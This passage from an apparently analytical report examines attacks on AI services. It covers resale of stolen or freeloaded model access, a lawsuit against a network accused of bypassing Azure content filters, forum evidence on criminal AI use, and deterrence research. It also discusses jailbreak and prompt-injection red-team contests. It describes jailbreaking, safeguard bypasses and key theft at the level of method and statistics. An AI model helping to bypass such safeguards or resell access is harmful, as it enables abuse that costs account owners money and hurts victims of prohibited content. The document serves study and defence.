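GreyNoise thinks different kinds of people ran the two main campaigns. In the smaller one, someone tested whether they could make servers contact an outside address. GreyNoise thinks they were probably security researchers or people seeking the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, but says the scale and timing, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, pushed the limits of acceptable research. The other campaign, which used the two busy addresses, sent harmless questions to find out which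 AI model would answer. GreyNoise attributes it to a professional compiling a list of targets.

One of GreyNoise's reasons is that so many requests "represent investment." This is a weak argument, because 80,469 sessions in eleven days is one every 12 seconds, which a single cheap computer can manage. The better evidence is the long record of attacks from both addresses on other kinds of software.

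One possible motive is selling access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from another security company, Pillar, describes a chain of businesses that find unprotected AI servers, test them and sell access to them. The shop at the end of the chain, silver.inc, offered models from more than 30 providers. *Active Campaign Detected*, the full version of the same research, links silver.inc to one of GreyNoise's two addresses. Pillar and GreyNoise were therefore probably watching some of the same activity, and adding their totals together could count it twice.

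Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from what they believe was a group other than silver.inc. Their most useful finding for a forecast is that the tests linked to silver.inc came, on average, two to eight hours after public scans of the same servers. A server becomes visible to this kind of attacker when a scan finds it, even if nobody has heard of its owner.

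### The market for stolen access

LLMjacking, from "large language model" and "hijacking," means using somebody else's AI account or server without permission. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) traces the practice's growth from the first reports in May 2024 into a commercial market. A thief typically steals a key, a code that lets software use a paid account. A reseller then collects many keys on a proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the AI company and returns the answers. The AI company bills the keys' owners. Microsoft has sued one group that it accuses of stealing access to its AI services.

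Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) shows how good a bargain this can be for customers. One proxy charged $30 for 30 days, and in four and a half days its customers used AI services worth almost $50,000, by Sysdig's estimate. To pay for that use legitimately, the reseller would have needed monthly fees from about 1,650 customers, but 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig looked. The proxy's own counter showed only $21,868 because it priced all text at the rate companies charge for text a model reads, which is lower than the rate for text it writes.

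Many buyers want access for ordinary reasons. Sysdig found active communities on 4chan and Discord that used such proxies for role-play with AI characters and for sexual content. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login-system company Okta, lists the main attractions as low prices, some anonymity, and access from countries that AI companies do not serve. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large Chinese market for access to Anthropic's Claude, which is not officially available in China. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and software companies. They break Anthropic's rules, but most presumably want help with programming rather than crime.

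Much of the cheap access isn't stolen in the usual sense either. Qian explains that resellers open accounts in bulk to collect free credit, share one subscription among several customers, or exploit educational discounts. Some buy accounts opened with stolen credit cards, and nobody knows how large this share is. Willison (2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found a similar mixture, including resellers who route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes openly criminal sellers who advertise stolen login sessions together with software that checks whether the sessions still work.

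| Seller | Where the access came from | What customers paid | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy, early 2025 | Stolen keys | $30 for 30 days | Sysdig |
| silver.inc, January 2026 | Other people's AI servers and accounts | 40–60% of the official price | Cohen and Fogel |
| Chinese resellers, 2026 | Bulk accounts, shared subscriptions, some stolen cards | As little as 10% of the official price | Qian |
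| Poison Claude, July 2026 | Free credit for new Amazon cloud accounts | 5–15% of the official price | Okta |

These are often small businesses. A mistake in Poison Claude's website revealed that it had 881 users, and a similar service also had fewer than 1,000. The Chinese market is evidently much larger, but it too is made up of many firms, most of which handle only one or two steps, such as supplying phone numbers or running the proxy. Qian points out that this makes the market resilient, because an AI company that closes one reseller's accounts leaves the suppliers and customers in place.

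Sellers also cheat their customers, so the number of advertisements overstates how much access buyers actually get. Okta contacted a seller who offered an account for $40 and had a history of defrauding buyers. Others deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for the real model.

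People with no criminal business can now set up a similar service at home. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 free software projects that let other programs use the access an AI company gives away on its website or in its app. In one outside example, someone turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a programming assistant. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, so this use counts as an attack even when nobody has stolen a password.

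Ninety-three percent of these projects began in 2026, and the number of new projects per month rose from 41 in July to 91 in September. These figures probably exaggerate the growth, because a search late in 2026 misses older projects that their owners have deleted. Most of the projects attracted little interest, with a median of one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The top ten had 89 percent of all the stars, so, as with jailbreaks, a few people produce the projects that many others may use.

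Just over half of the projects drew on at least one of four well-known chatbots: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. This fits the idea that fame attracts attacks, but fame can't explain why 105 projects used DeepSeek's website and only 37 used ChatGPT's, even though ChatGPT has many more users. Among chatbots this well known, how easily outside software can use each website may matter more.

### One day after release

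Resellers can respond to a new model almost immediately. Sysdig found that one proxy offered DeepSeek's V3 within days of its release, and that a developer of the proxy software added R1 the day after its release, before the wider public had noticed it.

This is some of the better evidence that novelty matters, since customers who pay for access to AI models are likely to want the latest ones. But it concerns one developer, who may have followed the same specialist discussions that drew engineers to R1. Adding a model to the software is also only preparation for selling access to it. In early February 2025, when DeepSeek was already famous, Sysdig reported that another proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys. The supply of keys may therefore have come after the publicity, even though the software was ready before it.

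Nobody seems to have published equally precise timings for a model released in 2026. Okta's list of the models on sale at Poison Claude in July included Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's absence is poor evidence that resellers had become slower, because Anthropic had suspended the model for much of the time since its release in June, and Poison Claude depended on which models its Amazon accounts could provide.

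### Crime as small business

Stealing access to a model is different from using the model to commit other crimes. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines how far criminals have adopted AI, using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers used keywords to select 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. They used software to group these by topic and analyzed 3,203 of them closely. They later added discussions up to July 10, 2026.

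Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as a collection of small technology businesses. Most buy ready-made tools or rent services, as RapperBot's customers did, rather than invent anything, and they compete in crowded markets for small profits. A new technology spreads among them only if someone can make money from it on a large scale while keeping ahead of the police and the companies they target. Difficulty writing software rarely held these businesses back, so few of them needed a machine to do it.

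Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes that AI could produce. In the "Stand-Alone Complex," named after a Japanese science fiction series, one person buys a set of AI agents that does the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime," AI helps with programming and routine tasks, but criminal businesses remain much the same. They found hints of the first and much more of the second.

Skilled programmers on the forums saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary code. Beginners got little out of it and tended to prefer ready-made scripts. Chatbots sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, caused great excitement, but there was almost no evidence that anyone had done much with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was essentially ChatGPT without restrictions. AI had made the most difference in businesses that already depended on volume and automation, such as spam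 websites, social media bots and romance scams.

The forums also provide evidence about guardianship. By late 2024, users were complaining that jailbreaks for the leading chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the companies' safeguards help even though people can get around them, because repeated small delays make it harder to build a business on a jailbreak.

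In 2026, Claude became a normal programming tool on the forums, as it did in legitimate companies. But people kept announcing projects they had finished with AI and then complaining that they could not make money from them. Obvious scams also became more common, usually fake offers to resell access to Claude. By the middle of the year, the researchers had found no sign that AI had transformed the technical side of cybercrime.

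This conclusion depends on what people are willing to discuss in public. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or the most professional criminals, but they argue that a real breakthrough would have led to a visible trade in tools and guides. That is plausible for a tool that its maker can sell to hundreds of customers, but less so for a fraud that works best when few people know about it. The data also end in July 2026, and AI companies have released more capable models since then.

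### Eighteen and twenty-seven months

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied fraudsters on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web, which people reach through the anonymity software Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026. They arranged the communities in six stages, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering money.

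The researchers searched this material for 32 terms related to AI, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake." Only 0.3 percent of posts and comments contained one, although the monthly number of mentions rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. The hacking community accounted for 62 percent of the mentions. The first mention in the bank-fraud community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the money-laundering community came after 27 months.

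These delays rest on only three mentions of AI in the banking community and five in the laundering one, so they may not reliably show how slowly AI spreads through crime. If three mentions fell at random over the roughly three years after ChatGPT's release, the first would come at least 18 months after the release about one time in eight. The laundering community's 27-month delay is much less likely to be chance if its five mentions were independent, but if they all came from one conversation, a delay that long would happen about one time in four.

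Talking about AI is also different from using it. A fraudster who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter to a bank has no reason to mention this on Dread. The search would have missed someone who wrote only "AI." The delays are less trustworthy than the overall pattern, which is that people who discuss hacking tools talk about AI far more often than people who discuss emptying bank accounts or laundering money.

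### Why developers and police see more

AI companies and the police describe heavier criminal use. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report that spies used the company's coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. They put losses from all cyber-enabled crime in the United States at $16.6 billion in 2024. The 2025 losses from AI-enabled fraud equal about 5 percent of that, a large share for a technology that forum users rarely mention in connection with banks.

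Each kind of evidence has its own bias. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that AI companies generally do not release the data behind their reports. They also cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's report that suggests the spies' attempts often failed. The FBI's figures depend partly on whether victims can tell that a criminal used AI, and some will wrongly blame AI while others will never notice it.

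An AI company, however, can see what people do with its model, including people who never post on a forum. Spies do not need advice from forums such as Dread, and professional fraud companies can train their own staff. The forum studies are therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed public, low-skilled cybercrime by mid-2026, but weak evidence about governments and large fraud operations. A developer that relied only on forums would probably underestimate its most capable attackers, though its own list of serious cases would not be enough to tell it how common such cases were.

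### Fast theft and slow change

Resellers added R1 in a day, while many criminals were still looking for a profitable use for AI more than three years after ChatGPT's release. This is probably because resellers have less work to do. A reseller already has customers, a way to take payment and software that handles many models, so adding another takes little effort, and its value is obvious from the AI company's published price. A fraudster has to work out what the model is good for, fit it into an existing scheme and find out whether it earns more than the old method, which probably still works.

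Resale was also slow at first. Hughes and colleagues found that discussions about reselling OpenAI credit did not increase until a few months after ChatGPT came out. By January 2025, the proxies already existed, and resellers only had to add the new model. Fraud could speed up in the same way. Once a criminal business has built a scheme around one model, it can switch to a better one as easily as a legitimate company can, so the slow adoption of the first few years may be a poor guide to how criminals will respond to later releases.

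The developer of a new model needs to prepare for these attackers in different ways. Resellers will probably want access from the first day, and unusual spending or many similar new accounts may reveal them. New kinds of fraud may appear only months later, after the extra staff who watched the launch have moved on.

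## Do laws, lawsuits and warnings reduce attacks?

Ethan Foltz, who ran the RapperBot botnet, agreed to plead guilty to a crime. Almost nobody else in the cases so far seems to have suffered anything worse than a lost account, so weak sanctions plausibly encourage attacks, but this is hard to test. The best evidence comes from occasions when somebody strengthened a sanction and researchers could see what attackers did next.

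### What an attacker risks

The mildest sanction is usually a closed account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing from a lawsuit described below, describes this process on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Software looks for harmful requests and suspicious patterns of use, and employees may review what it flags. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers can lose access if they ignore the email or if their abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

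A ban hurts more when the account is harder to replace. Azure customers have to give accurate names and contact details and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, so a ban could seriously harm a business. Someone banned from a free chatbot can often return with a new email address, and one of OpenClaw's add-on thieves was back within a day. A ban can also hit the wrong person. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account belongs to the victim of the theft, and the attacker loses only one key when it is closed.

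An attacker's chance of being banned is hard to estimate because a company knows how many accounts it closes but not how many attackers it never noticed.

An attacker can break a company's rules without breaking the law, and vice versa. Microsoft's rules for its AI services prohibit all erotic content, much of which is legal to write. A customer who uses a paid account to get an erotic story has broken the contract but probably no law. Conversely, the complaint accuses three people of accessing Azure unlawfully, although they did not appear to have made anything that Microsoft's terms forbid.

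One of Microsoft's claims, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, rests on entering computers without authorization, which describes people who steal keys much better than jailbreakers who use their own accounts. Microsoft also claims that the defendants violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It argues that copyright protects its AI software, including the content filters, and that the defendants got around the filters to reach parts of the software that were closed to them. If courts accepted that argument, some ordinary jailbreaking might also be unlawful.

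Lawsuits of this kind are rare. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's major actions against criminals and government hackers. Only one of its ten entries from September 2023 to June 2026 is about people stealing access to an AI service. Prosecutors need both a crime and a suspect they can reach, so most people who jailbreak chatbots probably face almost no risk of prosecution.

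### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and three forums

A new law can raise the penalty for a whole class of attackers. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them promptly on request. The House of Representatives passed it on April 28, 2025. On May 5, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such images, shut down after losing a crucial service provider. The act became law on May 19.

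Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors. They treated the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes as a single event because the two were a week apart, and compared the 23 weeks afterwards with the six months before.

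A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead if these sites were growing anyway, so the researchers used synthetic control. This method predicts how many deepfake posts there would have been without the event, based on sections of the same site that the law should not affect, such as those for ordinary pornography. As an invented example, suppose that before the vote, the deepfake section's weekly posts closely tracked 60 percent of section X's plus 40 percent of section Y's. If X gets 1,000 posts a week after the vote and Y gets 500, the prediction for the deepfake section is 800. If it actually gets 900, the estimated effect is 100 extra posts a week.

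The researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it, to judge whether such a gap could be chance. If several ordinary sections differ from their predictions by as much, the gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. In the table, "1st of 51" means that no other section differed more from its prediction, after adjusting for how well the method had fitted each section beforehand. The targeted section would rank first by chance about one time in 51.

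| Site and section | What was counted | Weekly change compared with prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
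| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

A "new contributor" is anyone who had not posted for two months, so some were returning users. The rise of 11.1 new contributors a week in Website B's AI section adds up to about 255 over the 23 weeks, compared with 3,715 contributors in that section during the whole study. The increase on Website A was ten times as large.

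4chan had the biggest increase but the weakest statistical evidence. The comparison covered only ten sections, so a section would rank first by chance one time in ten. The site had also been offline from April 14 to 25, just before the vote, and was still recovering when the researchers measured it. Its traffic was mostly relevant, since 86 percent of a sample of 1,000 threads opened with a request for a fake explicit image of a real person, often a girlfriend, classmate or coworker.

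### Why the posts increased

MrDeepfakes users may have moved to the other sites after it closed. The precedent is MrDeepfakes itself, which opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. But there seem to have been too few of these users to explain the rise in new contributors elsewhere. An earlier study counted 1,880 users who had posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes, whereas Website A alone gained about 2,560 more new contributors than predicted. This comparison is rough, because one person can be counted twice, and someone who only looked at MrDeepfakes might start posting elsewhere. The timing is stronger evidence against this explanation, because Website A began to exceed its prediction in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed.

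Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law, or were reacting to a British deadline of March 16 for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal material. Website A gained AI posts and would be a sensible place to move, since it appears to ignore removal requests, but Website B also gained them, and it seems to honor such requests.

Publicity for the law might also have advertised the activity. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) cites a suggestion that warning signs can encourage petty crimes such as pickpocketing in this way. The number of new contributors in Website B's AI section did rise immediately after the vote, but the number of posts there dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed until mid-July, long after the vote had stopped being news.

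The growing popularity of AI images in general would fit the findings at least as well. AI image tools were spreading throughout this period, and a prediction based on ordinary pornography cannot account for that. On Website B, the AI section grew unusually fast while the sections for fakes and celebrities did not, as we would expect if this were the cause. The site had only recently introduced its AI label, which covers anything made with AI and so presumably includes pictures of people who don't exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may also have started to avoid the other two labels.

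The study therefore doesn't establish that the Act caused more abuse, although it sometimes describes the result that way. Its findings make a large deterrent effect in the first five months unlikely, but the growth could have masked a small one.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that many members of such forums knew about the regulations but were not worried about them. The study covered 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, when publishing these images was already a federal crime. The Act had apparently made punishment more severe without convincing these members that they were likely to be punished.

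Companies were more responsive, since they can be located and can lose banking services and customers. Civitai, a large website for sharing image-generating models, changed its policies in April 2025 because it expected closer scrutiny. Medeiros and colleagues cite its policy on the likenesses of real people as evidence that a hosting service can act effectively. Forum members adapted by sharing models and instructions through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps.

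The platforms' duty to remove images on request took effect only in May 2026. Both studies' data end in 2025, so neither can show whether it helped. The duty will probably help least on the kind of site that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Website A offers no formal way to request removal, and 4chan's posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

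In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. The company alleges in its complaint that a network it calls Storm-2139 stole the keys and built software that let other people use them. Members sold access, along with instructions for making illicit content, and the network produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

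In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over an alleged scheme to bypass AI safety measures. The court let it seize a website central to the scheme. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators and use expedited discovery to demand evidence sooner than usual. These orders were preliminary and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

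Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the filings became public on January 10, 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members reacted immediately. They speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and what might happen to them, and some posted the names, photographs and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else, and one email accusing a member called "drago" arrived the next day.

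In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft says the reaction shows that legal action can have a "powerful deterrent impact." The panic does suggest that members suddenly thought somebody could find them, and in research on deterrence, the perceived chance of getting caught matters most. But members who blamed each other did not necessarily stop, and publishing the lawyers' details does not suggest caution. Microsoft also gives no count of attempts before and after the lawsuit.

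Ordinary customers still had a low chance of being sued. According to one of the emails, a proxy selling stolen Azure access had more than 3,500 users. The amended complaint lists seven unnamed users as defendants. If the email was accurate, Microsoft sued fewer than one user in 500.

Microsoft's list of cases includes arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt over another. For Storm-2139, it lists seized domains but no arrests. Police may still be investigating, but eighteen months after the lawsuit, the visible penalties were that the group had lost some websites and four people had been publicly named.

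The wider trade in stolen access continued. Eleven days after the filings became public, a developer added DeepSeek's R1 to proxy software that resellers used, and sellers such as silver.inc and Poison Claude were operating in 2026. Storm-2139 may still have shrunk, since seizing a website stops its customers from using it even if the lawsuit doesn't scare them. In an earlier case, Microsoft says it cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent after acting against a group that had created some 750 million fake accounts. That drop reflects better detection as well as the seizure.

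### Warning banners on decoy computers

Laws and lawsuits coincide with so many other changes that their effects are hard to isolate. A warning message is easier to test, because researchers can decide at random who sees it. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers and showed a warning banner to people who broke into some of them. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

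The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that people who keep offending do less of it or take more care. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast internet connections, perhaps because those machines were more useful to the intruder. A company that only counted attacks would have seen no improvement, because the number of attempts stayed about the same.

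Later trials had mixed results. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a message about surveillance. A news item reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange, apparently about the same trial, reports that intruders entered 8 percent fewer commands across almost 700 computers. Howell and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Jones compared a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat on a network outside the United States. The moral appeal deterred intruders, but those who saw either threat typed more commands.

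Howell and colleagues point out that some commands let an intruder look for signs of a guardian, much as a burglar checks whether anyone is home. A threat could therefore lead intruders to type more commands because they have become more careful, not necessarily because they are defying it.

Another trial, published by Testa, Maimon and colleagues in 2017, varied both the banner and whether the intruder had an administrator's powers, according to *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017). The banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders moved around the computer or changed who could open its files, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs, classes warning banners as "Ineffective." Across several studies, the banners did not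 deter intruders from engaging with the computer, though they slightly shortened their visits.

Maimon thinks the 2014 findings apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more skilled intruders, according to START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. The findings may not apply to chatbots either, because people who have broken into a computer already know they are trespassing, while someone trying a first jailbreak may not know that anyone objects.

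### Police action against services that sell attacks

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data to study how arrests, court cases and shutdowns affected booters, which are cheap services that carry out DDoS attacks for anyone who pays. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, and shutting down a single booter reduced them only briefly. Broader action had longer-lasting effects. Attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks after the website HackForums closed a market where booters advertised, and fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after an FBI operation against many booters in December 2018.

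From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during that period, while attacks on American ones kept rising. This was not a randomized trial, and the comparison is informative only if many British customers attack British targets. The advertisements seem to have done better than the banners on decoy computers, perhaps because they could reach people before they had bought anything, whereas the banners reached people who had already broken in.

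### Whether weak sanctions predict attacks

The clearest reductions came from taking away something attackers needed, such as a marketplace or a group of suppliers. This works even on people who don't fear punishment, but only until they find a replacement. Threats of punishment did little to deter people already committed to an activity. They may have put off beginners searching for a booter, and seem to have influenced companies like Civitai. Storm-2139's members took notice when Microsoft began to identify them, but nobody has shown that they attacked less.

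Weak sanctions are still not a good predictor of which systems people will attack, because the likely penalty for most people who attack a public chatbot is much the same everywhere, a closed account at worst. Weak sanctions may help to explain why attacks on AI systems are so common overall, but they can't explain why one chatbot gets more attacks than another. They are useful in a forecast only when a system's users expect noticeably more or less trouble than users elsewhere. Grok's users, for example, may have expected less after seeing Musk join in.

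An AI company could test directly whether a higher chance of detection reduces attack intensity. When it catches users attempting a jailbreak, it could tell a random half of them that a person will review their accounts, and show the rest an ordinary refusal. It could then compare later attempts per user in the two groups, but it would need to include attempts by people who came back under new accounts.

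## Who should test a system before release

Threats of punishment seem to deter few people who are already set on attacking AI systems, which gives developers more reason to find the faults first. Many developers ask a group of people, called a red team, to attack a system so that they can fix the faults the team finds. Thousands of volunteers have also joined public red-team events. The usefulness of these tests for a forecast depends on how closely the testers resemble the people who attack a system after its release.

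### Who takes part

The hacker conference DEF CON hosted a large early test of language models in 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. The organizers wanted testers from outside the AI companies. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the participants included 220 community college students and others from organizations that new technology tends to leave out. Participants held 17,469 conversations in total, or about eight each, so most had little time to develop an attack.

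Online contests last longer. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 contest that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a safeguard on its model Claude, and it reports the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The security company Gray Swan runs regular contests with support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers its contest of March and April 2025, which included some models not yet released. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

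| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | About 210 | $37,500 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 | About 890 | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | About 900 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, hidden attacks | 464 | 272,000 | About 590 | $40,000 |

The contests define an attempt differently, so their averages are only roughly comparable. Still, contest participants seem far more persistent than most people who attack systems at home. Anthropic's participants spent about 11 hours each, while most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed spent no more than an afternoon on an attack.

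Prizes have since grown. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the contest on hidden attacks between January and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional report of a critical flaw (Pogorelec 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Microsoft paid $2.3 million through its 2026 Zero Day Quest, whose participants came from more than 20 countries and ranged from high school students to professors (WindPress, *Zero Day Quest 2026*).

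Other programs recruit people for their knowledge of a place or language. In late 2024, over 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, in an exercise described in Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In July 2026, Microsoft announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of regional specialists. One laboratory, at the University of Washington, received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026) in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support*. Microsoft argues in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team has all the languages and expertise that testing needs.

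These programs widen the range of testers' nationalities and languages more than the range of their motives. University of Tokyo (2024) reports that the six people who traveled from Japan to the Singapore event came from two universities, a national research center, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association. They could judge Japanese stereotypes well, but probably had little in common with someone who wants to spread them.

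### A few people produce most of the results

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88 percent of the attempts. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, while everyone else averaged about 80. One person supplied all 63 attacks in the most versatile family, and together those attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other families also came from one person each.

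Anthropic's tests were even more lopsided. In an earlier private program, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, according to the technical paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Another HackAPrompt winner, Valen Tagliabue, was among the four.

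This does not show that the public is better at finding faults than invited experts. The private program tested a prototype that refused many harmless requests, while the public challenge apparently used a more permissive version. Unlike real attackers, the public participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer counted.

Four of the 339 participants won, or about 1.2 percent. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic's results show all 339 passing the first level, which suggests that the total probably leaves out people who never passed a level. If the company had picked 50 of the 339 at random, it would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the four winners. Large contests are useful partly because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. Kahn reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

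### What contests select for

Rewards influence which models contest participants attack. HackAPrompt let people choose among three models, and its organizers expected the default, GPT-3, to be the most popular. It received only 10 percent of the prompts on the contest's practice page. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double points they gave for beating ChatGPT and a $2,000 prize for the third model, although some participants also found the third model easier to fool. A company therefore can't use contest data to predict which of its products people will attack without such rewards.

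Rewards also affect who turns up. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a contest to find innocent-looking requests that make image generators produce harmful images. The contest offered a leaderboard place and a chance to publish at a workshop, so its organizers aimed their publicity at academics. Of the 214 people who tried the system, 88 submitted something. Cash prizes attract a broader group, but most entrants earn nothing, so people who enter need spare time and some confidence that they can win.

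Difficulty further narrows the pool of contestants. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which only 217 of 504 registrants took part. About 98 percent of those participants solved the introductory task, and 34 percent solved the last one. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that 41.1 percent of users on another platform never solved a challenge. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Contests are therefore getting better at finding skilled attackers, but their entrants are becoming less representative of people like Grok's users, who needed no skill.

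Permission to attack a system has mixed effects on testers. *To Err is AI* (2024), about a later DEF CON event, points out that hackers who report flaws in ordinary software are protected from prison, and that good relations between hackers and companies took decades to build. Such protection brings in careful people who would otherwise stay away. But testers with permission lose the pleasure of breaking a rule, and in a private test they also lose their audience. Gray Swan's private contests for AI companies, for example, admit only vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements.

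Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names in their contest so that participants would not favor particular ones, and most models drew similar numbers of attackers. This made the comparison of defenses fair, but it also removed the effect of a model's fame, one of the main influences a forecaster wants to measure.

A contest with fixed targets can show that a model resists those targets, but it doesn't test for misuses that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and the DEF CON event had a game board. KQED reports that defaming a celebrity earned 20 points at DEF CON and getting a model to show bias against a group earned 50. Organizers need fixed targets to judge entries fairly, but they have to guess what people will want when they choose them.

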